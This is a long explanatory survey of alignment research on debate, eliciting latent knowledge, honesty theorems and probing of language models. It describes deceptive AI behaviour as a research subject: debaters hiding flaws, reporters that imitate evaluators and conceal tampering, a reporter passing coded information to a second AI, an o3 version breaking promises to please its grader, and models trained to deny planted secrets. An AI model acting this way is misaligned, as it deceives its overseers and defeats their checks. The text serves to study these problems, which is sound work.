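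In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. If a number several hundred digits long is the product of two large primes, a quick test can show that it is not prime. The test does not reveal the factors, however, and no efficient method is known for finding them on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of the intervals contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one interval does, but neither knows which. If the opponent picks the wrong interval, everything the dishonest debater says from then on is true, and the dishonest debater wins.

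The opponent could win this debate by showing the judge the quick test, if the rules allowed it, but many arguments have no such test. The judge cannot side with every opponent who says there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. The 2018 theorem avoids this difficulty only because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find the factors.

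Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed that assumption. In their version, the honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem alone. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the problem is, so a person could supervise the writing of an entire contract by looking at a few sentences. They checked one of their main theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. A system that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, which loses much of the benefit of debating only the disputed part.

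### Betting on where the flaw is

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the short debates but changes the opponent's job. One system, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only states how likely each claim is to be true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. If it is right, it earns a reward proportional to the error. The judge checks only the last claim.

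Suppose the prover divides a false argument into four claims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 25 percent chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true claim, on which the estimate is off by only 0.25. If the prover hides the flaw the same way at every level, the error falls to about 0.06 at the second level and to less than 0.001 at the fifth, where there are 1,024 small claims. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by doing this. Similarly, a code reviewer who can't find a bug can still say which parts of a program look risky and ask for tests of them.

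This also hurts honest provers, because an estimator can give low probabilities to the parts of a sound argument. The method therefore works only for arguments that still hold when there is some doubt about their parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability and measure it with a number, ρ. If each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong.

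Suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works. To overturn the majority, an opponent would have to discredit a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If the opponent picks them at random, each favourable study has a 1 in 4 chance of being discredited, but the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 100 steps that must all be correct, one wrong step ruins the conclusion. If each step is equally likely to be the wrong one, each has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 100.

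An honest prover can always win if it has a stable argument and knows the answer to every part. If it can find only unstable arguments, the method rejects them even when they are correct. This is sensible for safety, but it excludes much of mathematics as people usually write it, because the conclusion of a long proof depends on every step.

The method can also require a lot of computation. The guarantee against dishonest provers needs an estimator whose computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each step. That factor is 64 for two claims, 4,096 for four and more than a billion for ten. The guaranteed reward for an honest prover is also small, at 1/ρ^(d+1) for an argument with d levels. With ρ at 4 and five levels, it is 1/4,096, and the estimator's errors must be even smaller for the prover to gain by being honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they mitigate the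 problem of hidden flaws, which is a fairer description than the "avoiding" in their title. Three of them found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an early version of their main theorem.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops proofs in which a single system, with no opponent, answers a verifier's questions. It extends these proofs to calculations that use human judgement at some steps.

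### When the advantage is learned

These results show that a winning argument for the truth exists, or that an honest system has enough computing power to make it once it knows the answer. They do not show whether training will find the argument. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) consider this the more important question. They argue that an AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computing power than from facts it has learned about the world. No computer is likely to solve the hardest cases of the problems in these theorems. When a program such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve such a problem, it has probably learned which cases occur in nature.

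Barnes and Christiano had already distinguished knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by generalising from data, in a passage that BlueDot Narrated reproduces. Debate is best suited to the first kind. A sum breaks down into smaller sums, but it is hard to see how a network that recognises race from the texture of an X-ray could break its answer into claims that a radiologist can check.

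Lechner and colleagues model training as a long series of yes-or-no questions. For each one, the debaters propose an answer and exchange arguments, and the judge declares which answer the arguments support. The debaters know the set of rules the judge might use to decide which arguments are convincing, but not which rule the judge follows. They never find out the true answer. A mistake is a proposed answer that differs from the truth, whatever the judge decides.

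Lechner and colleagues measure how hard it is to learn from a given set of possible judges by a number, d, which they call the debate learning dimension. They calculate it from a tree of every way the training could go, with a branch for each answer and set of arguments the debaters might try. Each verdict in the tree must fit at least one of the possible judges. They proved that debaters who cooperate and follow the best fixed strategy make at most d mistakes, even when the questions and verdicts are as unhelpful as possible, and that no fixed strategy can guarantee fewer.

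One of their examples, with d set to 5, repeats a single question with 20 possible arguments. If the true answer is "yes", exactly one will convince the judge, but the debaters don't know which. If the answer is "no", none will. The two debaters can try two arguments in each round, so they need ten rounds to try them all and cannot be sure of the answer until then. By alternating between "yes" and "no", they make at most five mistakes, and no fixed strategy guarantees fewer.

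### The cost of a few wrong verdicts

In the same example, suppose a fallible judge fails to recognise the convincing argument up to three times. The debaters must then try every argument four times before they can rule it out. That takes 40 rounds, and alternating answers can produce 20 mistakes instead of five.

Lechner and colleagues proved that, for every d, there are sets of judges for which k wrong verdicts force the debaters to make on the order of d × k mistakes. In this example, any strategy makes about 15 mistakes on average in the worst case. They also found a strategy that averages fewer than 16 × k × d mistakes for every set of judges with a finite d.

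When a learner eventually sees the true answers, a few wrong ones do much less harm, and over time its error rate approaches that of the feedback. Debaters, however, see only whether their arguments convinced the judge. If d is 20 and the judge is wrong in 10 out of 1,000 rounds, the worst case is about 200 mistakes, so a 1 percent error rate in the judge becomes 20 percent in the system being trained. This assumes that the wrong verdicts fall where they do the most harm, and nobody knows the value of d for a human judge. But human judges do make mistakes, and a dishonest debater would have a reason to look for cases where they do.

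### Opponents or partners

Lechner and colleagues also question whether the debaters should be opponents. In the usual scheme, each is rewarded for winning. An opponent facing an unbeatable argument loses whatever it says, so if designers judge opponents by their worst case, an opponent that always concedes looks as good as one that argues back. In a small example, a debater facing an opponent that always concedes has a 1 in 4 chance of settling permanently on a wrong answer. Penalising the opponent only for losses it could have avoided reduces the expected number of mistakes to at most 1.5.

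Even with this improved reward, opposed debaters can fail where partners succeed. In another example, the judge's verdict on one recurring question always reveals the truth. Partners learn the answer the first time and make at most one mistake, while opposed debaters can keep being wrong half the time. The example also includes other questions on which no debater can be sure of winning more than half its debates, so a debater that keeps guessing at the recurring question still meets the standard for optimal play. A debater that remembers the verdict also meets that standard, so the example shows only that competition can fail to produce learning, not that it must.

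Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating systems. These systems share the goal of making few mistakes, but a developer who doesn't know the true answers cannot reward that goal directly. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but decided against it because the two could agree on a consistent set of lies.

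## The problem of getting a system to report what it knows, 2021–2026

Debate, amplification and reward modelling all help people judge answers that they could not judge alone. If a system already has the information they need, asking for it would be simpler, provided the system reports it honestly. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report published by the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a system to report what it knows honestly. They argued that this problem, which the center calls ELK, would remain even if debate and amplification worked as intended.

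### The vault and the diamond

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. A person can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the vault's many sensors and machines, so an AI system operates them. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the current camera picture and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show afterwards. People judge whether the predicted pictures look good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted pictures score well.

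A person can follow a simple plan, such as shutting a door in front of a robber. A more complicated plan might replace the diamond with a fake or feed the camera a false picture. The predicted pictures would look perfect, so the plan would score well. But if the predictor gets those pictures right because it models the tampering, it contains the information the person is missing.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter answered "no," a person could reject the plan without understanding it.

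### Two reporters with the same score

Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer. For example, they might let a weak AI run the vault so that any tampering is obvious. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this training could produce. The honest one, which they call the direct translator, puts what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into words. The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the actions and predicted pictures alone.

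| Is the diamond still there? | Honest reporter | Human simulator | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it and tapes a photo crookedly over the lens | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it and the camera shows a flawless false picture | No | Yes | Yes (wrong) |

In the first three cases, which are suitable for training, both reporters match every label, so the score gives no reason to prefer the honest one. The fourth case would distinguish the two reporters, but the developers cannot use it because the person gets it wrong.

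If one undetected theft slips into 1,000 training cases by accident, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the honest reporter matches 999, so training favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues think developers could manage this problem, for example by penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong. They also note that if 10,000 examples are enough for training, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable. At 1 in 100,000, about 90 percent of training sets of that size would contain no errors. They are more worried that both reporters match the labels equally well when every label is correct.

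"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" tests possible remedies through a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which the method would produce the human simulator. The situation must be possible but needn't be likely, because the goal was a method that would keep working however capable AI systems became. A counterexample is therefore not a prediction that the method will fail in practice.

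### More sensors

An obvious remedy is to install more cameras and microphones and hide some of them from the system. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers a version in which the predictor never trains on the extra sensors, but the people labeling the cases can see their readings. The extra sensors would catch some tampering that the main camera missed. The human simulator could adapt by predicting the readings of all the sensors and what a person would conclude from them. It might detect the hidden sensors or infer their positions from the developers' past choices, and its estimate would not have to be exact.

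People could also investigate afterwards, for example by X-raying the room, and ask an AI to suggest experiments that would expose any tampering. But the AI might suggest an experiment that does the tampering itself, which would make an untouched vault look suspicious. Exposing real tampering might still take less time than carrying out new tampering, so people could treat an alarming result from a short experiment as a warning.

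A formula from the same article shows how this test can fail. Suppose that producing an alarming result in an untouched vault takes 200 steps of tampering, while exposing an AI's earlier tampering takes N steps if the AI spent 10N + 100 steps on it. If the AI spent 200 steps, exposing the tampering takes only 10, so the test works. If the AI spent 3,100 steps, exposing it takes 300, more than the 200 needed for an untouched vault, so the most heavily compromised vault looks the safest.

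Christiano and colleagues still recommend many independent sensors as a precaution, but relying on them is dangerous. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns that repeatedly improving the measurements could lead to systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically.

### Better-informed teachers

The training cases could distinguish between the two reporters if the labels came from somebody who knew more than the person watching the camera. In one proposal, a human operator runs the vault, tries to fool a human observer, and then labels the case. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person might think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer answers that the diamond is safe, and the operator's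 label marks that answer wrong.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to training an honest persona in a language model. If an outside reviewer could write the training examples from the model's output alone, the persona could learn to imitate that reviewer. The method therefore uses a second model that is also told which of two responses came from biased instructions and which from unbiased ones.

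The breaker replies that the human simulator can imitate a better observer who checks all 100 flaws. The simulator would then be right about every trick a human operator could devise, but it would still miss a trick that depends on something no person knows, such as an undiscovered way to corrupt a computer's memory through its transistors. No human operator can produce training cases that use such a trick.

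AI assistants could teach the operator more science, and methods such as debate and amplification might make their help trustworthy. Even if all this works, Christiano and colleagues argue, training a network to predict something may take much less compute than discovering an explanation that people can follow. For example, a system that explains why a protein folds as it does might take far more compute to train than one that only predicts its shape. A predictor trained with the same amount of compute as the AI teachers could then contain knowledge that none of them has.

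### Preferring simple reporters

Developers could also penalise complexity, which should favour the honest reporter over the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the honest reporter only has to find a few facts and translate them.

Whether a penalty on complexity favours the honest reporter depends on how hard the predictor is to translate. If it takes 10 million numbers to describe how people reason and 1 million to translate a small predictor's facts into words, the penalty favours the honest reporter. A larger predictor might track individual atoms, and even finding the diamond would then require a long chain of definitions. If that translation takes 20 million numbers, the penalty favours the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues concede that their example with atoms is not very realistic, but existing networks are already complicated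 enough that translating them might be a large task.

They were more hopeful about penalising computing time, because the honest reporter can reuse work the predictor has already done. The penalty would fail if imitating a person's reasoning turned out to be quick, but they could not rule out that a cleverly chosen set of training cases would make it work.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) compares another proposal to a way of exposing a fake translator. Someone who pretends to translate Chinese by making up plausible sentences will "translate" Klingon just as fluently. Developers could similarly connect the reporter to a different predictor and penalise it if its answers still made sense. But a human simulator could pass this test by talking nonsense whenever it detected that it was not connected to the usual predictor.

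### The prize contest

In the 2021 report, Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50 percent that a solution exists even for the worst case, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year. The Alignment Research Center then invited proposals from the public in January and February 2022. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*.

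A proposal won a prize by getting past every counterexample published by then, which did not mean that it solved the problem. The organisers answered each main type of winning proposal with a new counterexample. Most submissions explored approaches that the organisers had already considered.

The largest group of winners proposed rewarding the reporter for being useful to a second AI, which might use its answers to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. Honest answers carry information about what is happening, so they should help more than a person's guesses would. However, the reporter could pass coded information to the second AI by varying its wording or making up claims about things nobody will check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

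Another winner, Sam Marks, proposed penalising sudden changes of answer. In a series of robberies, for example, a screen showing a false picture might slide in front of the camera, taking one second the first time, half a second the next, and so on. By the tenth robbery, the screen moves so fast that no frame captures its movement. The robbery and the honest reporter's answers have hardly changed since the ninth attempt, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The organisers replied that the predictor may represent similar events differently. If it stores what it knows as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning.

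Some entrants suggested training the system to imitate a series of increasingly careful evaluators, then asking it how a perfect evaluator would answer. The organisers objected that the system might learn to imitate an evaluator only somewhat better than those in training, or behave badly when asked about one that had never existed.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of this idea. They trained a language model to check a user's answers to one-digit addition problems, and told it each time how easily the evaluator could be swayed. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for accepting it, with s between 0.5 and 1.5. After training, they told the model that the evaluator could not be swayed at all, a setting absent from its training. It wrongly agreed with the user 21.6 percent of the time on average, compared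 with 47.9 percent for a model trained without the descriptions. Six of the nine training runs worked well, but in the other three the model kept its tendency to agree.

The test was easier than the vault problem in one important way. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned more than accepting it, so the model had been exposed to evaluators who rewarded honesty. In the vault problem, no evaluator in training rewards the reporter for reporting a theft that nobody can detect.

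### A weather reporter in a causal diagram

The game between builder and breaker can rule out only methods that someone proposes. Friedl and colleagues state the problem mathematically to show what whole classes of training methods cannot do. They represent the world as a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second.

Their example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather after reading a report from a weather station. The diagram contains these variables:

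- M₁, M₂ and M₃ are the reported temperature, rainfall and wind speed.
- Y is whether the sun was shining, which the station did not record.
- Q is the question, D is the system's answer, and U is its score in training.

Arrows run from Y to the measurements, because sunshine affects them, and from the measurements and the question to D, because the system sees both before it answers. A variable is observable for the system if it has an arrow into D, and latent otherwise. The developers have their own list of observable variables, O. In this example they see the same measurements as the system, so the sunshine is latent for both. No arrow can run from Y to U, because developers cannot score an answer against a fact they do not have.

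A distribution shift replaces the probabilities of one or more variables. For instance, reports might start to come from a country where the temperature averages 20°C instead of 10°C. Friedl and colleagues call a system robustly capable if it makes the best possible choice under every such shift. Suppose the wind gauge jams at zero and the system receives this information. If its score depends on the real wind, a robustly capable system stops answering "no wind" and estimates the wind as well as it can from the other measurements.

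A training strategy consists of a scoring rule that uses only variables in O, a procedure for collecting examples under an available set of conditions S, and an algorithm that turns the initial system into a trained one. To solve the problem, a strategy must produce a system that is robustly capable and answers honestly, even about the sunshine.

### Honest answers and true answers

An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, so that D = Y. An answer y is honest if the system's own model of the world, marked A, makes no other answer more probable:

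Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible ŷ

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time, and so occasionally makes an honest but false call. Another wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes and overrules a correct report. That call is also honest, but the mistake comes from a bad model of the world rather than bad information.

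Honesty and truthfulness coincide when neither problem arises. The observations must settle the question, so that in the true model one value of Y has probability 1. The system must also have an accurate model. The theorem by Richens and Everitt on causal world models implies that if a system never falls more than δ short of the best possible score, its probabilities are off by at most Cδ, where C is a constant that depends on the environment. If y* is the true value, then:

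Pr_A(Y = y* | observations) ≥ 1 − Cδ

When Cδ is less than ½, the system assigns the true value a probability above ½, so its honest answer must be true. If C is 5, this holds for any δ below 0.1.

This result does not apply to every question, because a report of temperature, rainfall and wind often leaves it uncertain whether it is sunny. Rewarding true answers still encourages honesty in those cases. If the system thinks there is a 60 percent chance of sunshine, it expects to earn the reward 60 percent of the time by answering "sunny" and 40 percent of the time by answering "not sunny".

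### An evaluator who makes predictable mistakes

Developers cannot reward truth directly. They can only reward agreement with an evaluator, E, which may be a person or a program. The system scores 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. Friedl and colleagues call the evaluator's mistakes learnable if, under some training condition, the best guess about the verdict differs from the best guess about the truth:

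most probable value of E, given the observations ≠ most probable value of Y, given the observations

They prove that every robustly capable system is then an evaluation simulator. Suppose the sky was overcast on 80 of 100 warm, dry days, but the evaluator assumed it was sunny on 90 of them. Always answering "overcast" would match the evaluator on 10 days, while always answering "sunny" would match on 90. Any system with the highest possible score must therefore answer "sunny", even though it has worked out that the sky was probably overcast.

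Random mistakes do not have this effect. If the evaluator knew the truth but mislabeled a random 10 percent of days, "overcast" would still match about 74 times out of 100, and honest reports would still score higher.

This result covers only systems that earn the highest possible score. If an evaluator makes one predictable mistake in 10,000 cases, an honest system still scores almost as high as possible, and real training could easily stop at such a system. Christiano and colleagues likewise expected that a training method with some built-in preference for honesty could tolerate a few errors.

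### Perfect feedback in training

The impossibility theorem applies even when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. It assumes only that the evaluator is right under every condition in S and wrong under some condition outside S. Two goals then fit the training equally well:

- U = 1 if D is the most probable value of Y, and 0 otherwise
- Ũ = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise

The best answers for a system that aims to be honest are also the best for one that aims to simulate the evaluator under every condition in S, but they differ when the evaluator errs. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training strategy that is indifferent between all systems robustly capable on S may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

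A meteorologist might judge every weather report from temperate countries correctly but mistake desert haze for cloud. Two systems might both perform perfectly in training on temperate weather, but in the desert one might correctly report sunshine while the other reports cloud, as the meteorologist would.

An indifferent strategy may return any system that gets a perfect score in training. A system that imitates the evaluator gets a perfect score, so the strategy may return it. This proof is essentially the argument about the two reporters in the vault, but it covers any choice of training examples that leaves out the evaluator's mistakes.

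### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out certainty. Friedl and colleagues define indifference by what the developers know, so a strategy counts as indifferent if it might return either system "for all the developers know". A method that produced an honest system 999 times out of 1,000 would be consistent with the theorem, as would one that always produced an honest system if nobody could prove that it did.

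The assumption of indifference matters just as much, because real training favours some systems over others. Harris and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler rules first. If honest reporting is simpler than imitating an evaluator, ordinary training might favour it without anyone inspecting the network. According to the paper's abstract, no strategy that depends only on behaviour can produce honesty with certainty. That claim is broader than the theorem, because a strategy that judges systems only by their behaviour can still tend towards simple ones.

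This preference probably helps in some cases. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes miniature versions of the vault, such as a grid in which a robot protects a diamond from a robber under two cameras. The center expects simple training to work on these, because imitating a person would be no easier than reporting the facts. The article also proposes using evidence from inside the predictor to test whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. The theorem does not cover this method.

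Experiments can test whether ordinary training favours honesty in large models, and one result from 2026 is discouraging. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model did what its developers intended or what it believed would earn reward from its grader, the automatic process that scores its work. The two look the same when the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

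To separate the influence of a grader's preferences from that of company leaders' preferences, the researchers trained copies of the model on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who value honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

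| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise mainly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, which is how an evaluation simulator would behave. The experiment concerns promises, not reports of hidden facts, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. Safety training might also change the result. Even so, the result weakens the hope that training for good scores will favour honesty by default. Højmark and colleagues warn that adding more varied training cases may not help, because a model that correctly anticipates its grader will score well on those too.

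The results on honesty coinciding with truth and on learnable mistakes also assume, like the world-model theorem behind them, that an answer cannot change the facts that determine its score. This assumption holds for questions about yesterday's weather, but it may not hold for a reporter whose answers decide which plan the vault carries out. The impossibility theorem does not depend on it.

### When people and machines use different concepts

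Friedl and colleagues assume throughout that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables. They leave open what an honest answer about sunshine would be if the system's model contains nothing that corresponds to sunshine. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, calls learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's "the core difficulty".

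The mapping is sometimes easy. A predictor might record what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The reporter can find the points that contain the diamond and check which description fits.

Getting a system to report what it knows is harder if people's concepts are partly mistaken. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, questioning a system whose model contains viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and people ask the system whether there was miasma. If a virus was responsible, "yes" is a reasonable translation, because people use the word for whatever makes guests fall ill together. If a terrorist had obtained the guest list and poisoned all ten, "yes" would be misleading. The human simulator answers "yes" both times, because people would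 infer miasma from what they saw in either case. To do better, an honest reporter needs a rule for what "miasma" refers to, and neither the training labels nor the definition of honesty supplies one.

Christiano and colleagues worried most about messier mismatches between an AI's concepts and human ones. They noted that researchers can recognise some structures in large language models but cannot recognise many others, some of which may have no short explanation in human terms.

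One speculative remedy is for people to adopt the machine's concepts. A computer would search for the change to a person's model of the world that most improved their predictions, and the person would then use the improved model to label training cases. But the model that predicts best may not include the concepts of diamonds, robbers or cameras. A person using it could predict every pixel of the camera's picture and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

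Christiano and colleagues limited the problem to questions that already have a clear meaning for people, such as whether a diamond is in a room or a person is alive. They thought honest answers to these might be enough to use powerful AI safely, because people who stay safe can work out harder questions later. This restriction excludes borderline cases such as miasma, but the system may still represent a clear fact about a diamond in terms that nobody recognises.

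## Reading knowledge from inside a network, 2022–2026

The impossibility theorem does not cover methods that examine a network's internal calculations, and since 2022 researchers have tried several on real language models.

### Activations and probes

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called an activation. The model's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations change with the text, so they can show what the model has computed about a particular sentence.

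A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation as its input. The usual kind computes a weighted sum, as Arthur Samuel's checkers program did, and converts it into a probability:

p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

To train a probe, researchers run the model on statements they know to be true or false and record the activations. They then adjust the probe's weights w and constant b, leaving the model unchanged, until the probability of truth, p, is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. For example, if an activation had only two entries, 2 and −1, and the probe had weights 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, the sum would be (1.5 × 2) + (0.5 × −1) − 1 = 1.5, and p would be about 0.82. The weights define a direction, and p rises as the activation moves along it.

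The test that found race in a disease detector worked the same way and had the same limitation, since a probe can find information that the network never uses. It can also find meaningless patterns. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions. They point out that probes and similar tools can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. A probe's success therefore means little without a comparison, such as the same probe applied to an untrained network.

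### Searching for truth without labels

An ordinary probe learns from human labels, including any mistakes in them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to do without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

Their method turns each question into a pair of statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no". It records the model's activation for each, then subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" statements from every "yes" activation, and likewise for "no". Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word came last. The probe gives the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the average of:

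loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5, since a probe that always gave 0.5 would satisfy the first term.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to encourage more wrong answers. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the method's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This result matters most for oversight, but it rests largely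 on that one model, because the wrong answers in the prompt did not mislead most of the others.

The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities against known answers and kept the better one.

### Other consistent patterns

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that a direction can satisfy these conditions without tracking truth. A direction that tracks whether most people believe a statement would nearly satisfy them, because people who accept a statement usually reject its negation. A probe that found this direction would be the human simulator from the vault problem.

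*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves more generally that arbitrary features can satisfy the conditions. For example, a probe could use any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. If the question has the property, the probe assigns probability 1 to the "yes" statement and 0 to the "no" statement. Otherwise, it does the reverse. The loss is zero for every question, even though the probabilities don't depend on which answer is correct. A linear probe can learn this rule only if the activations represent it in a suitable form, but the loss does not favor truth over any other pattern that they do represent that way.

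### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether probes still find the right answer when a model gives the wrong one. They trained eight models on 12 kinds of question, making 96 versions. Each version answered correctly if the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and made systematic mistakes if the name was "Bob". Bob's rule for addition, for example, was to accept a total whose first digit was one too high, such as 78 for 23 + 45.

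The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either. A probe that detects the correct answer corresponds to the honest reporter. One that detects the model's upcoming answer corresponds to the rival that matches every label, except that it predicts the model's output instead of a person's judgement.

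They measured success as the share of a gap that a probe recovered:

share recovered = (probe's AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts with correct labels. The floor is the AUC, measured against the correct answers, of a probe trained to predict Bob's mistakes. The best method, an ordinary labelled probe applied to pairs of "true" and "false" answers, recovered 89 percent of the gap between floor and ceiling. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. The best method still recovered 75 percent of the gap. With an average floor of 0.53 and ceiling of 0.87, that is an AUC of just under 0.79. Probes worked best on the middle layers. In layers closer to the output, it was harder to predict whether their outputs would match the truth or Bob's answers.

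The search for consistency did worse, recovering 54 percent of the gap in the harder test. It recovered only 15 percent when trained, as its inventors intended, on prompts of every kind. Bob's rules are also consistent, which may be why adding his prompts lowered the result.

The probes usually tracked the truth when the training data allowed either option, which is better than the worst-case arguments about the vault would suggest. But the experiment made this easier, because every model had also been trained to give the correct answers under Alice's name, so those answers had to be available somewhere in the network. In the vault, the system never has to state the hidden fact during training.

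Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector that needed no examples of wrong answers. It recorded what activations normally looked like on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUC of 0.95. Such a detector can show an overseer which answers to check, but it does not supply the correct ones.

### Models with planted secrets

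Bob gives wrong answers but does not try to hide anything. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One kind gave hints about a secret word without stating it. Another followed an instruction written in a simple code, such as one to reply in Polish, without revealing what the code said. A third gave advice suited to a user of one sex while claiming not to know the user's sex.

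A smaller language model acted as auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and had to guess the secret using one technique at a time. Some techniques used only text. In the simplest, the researchers began the secret-keeping model's reply with "My secret is:" and let the model finish the sentence. In another, they had that model write the user's next message, on the theory that it had learned to keep secrets only when speaking as the assistant.

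Other techniques used activations. The logit lens treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last layer and lists the words the model would produce next. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks an activation into a few components from a large learned set. Researchers then try to describe each component in words.

On questions that asked for the secret directly, writing the start of a message for the model succeeded more than 90 percent of the time for both the coded instruction and the user's sex. These rates are not directly comparable, because guessing the user's sex at random would succeed half the time and the auditor had five attempts at the instruction. Almost no technique worked for the secret word. The internal techniques helped with the other two secrets, but less than the text techniques did. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse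 a question without using its secret, so its activations may contain no trace of the secret.

To check that the internal readings came from the secret, the researchers took the same readings from the original models, before the secret training. These didn't help the auditor, except with the coded instruction, which the original model could already partly read. The researchers also found a flaw in an earlier draft of their study. They had trained two of the models on little except the secret, which left traces in the activations and made internal techniques look unrealistically good. Mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation reduced the problem.

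A secret that the words "My secret is:" can draw out is not well hidden, and one short training run may produce weaker secrecy than a model might acquire in other ways. Text alone has sometimes failed to reveal what a model hides. In an earlier exercise described in *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights march 25*, several teams looked for an objective that researchers had planted in a model, and the team with only ordinary access did not find it. Keyword searches helped in a later analysis, but only for people who knew what to search for.

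### Translating activations into words

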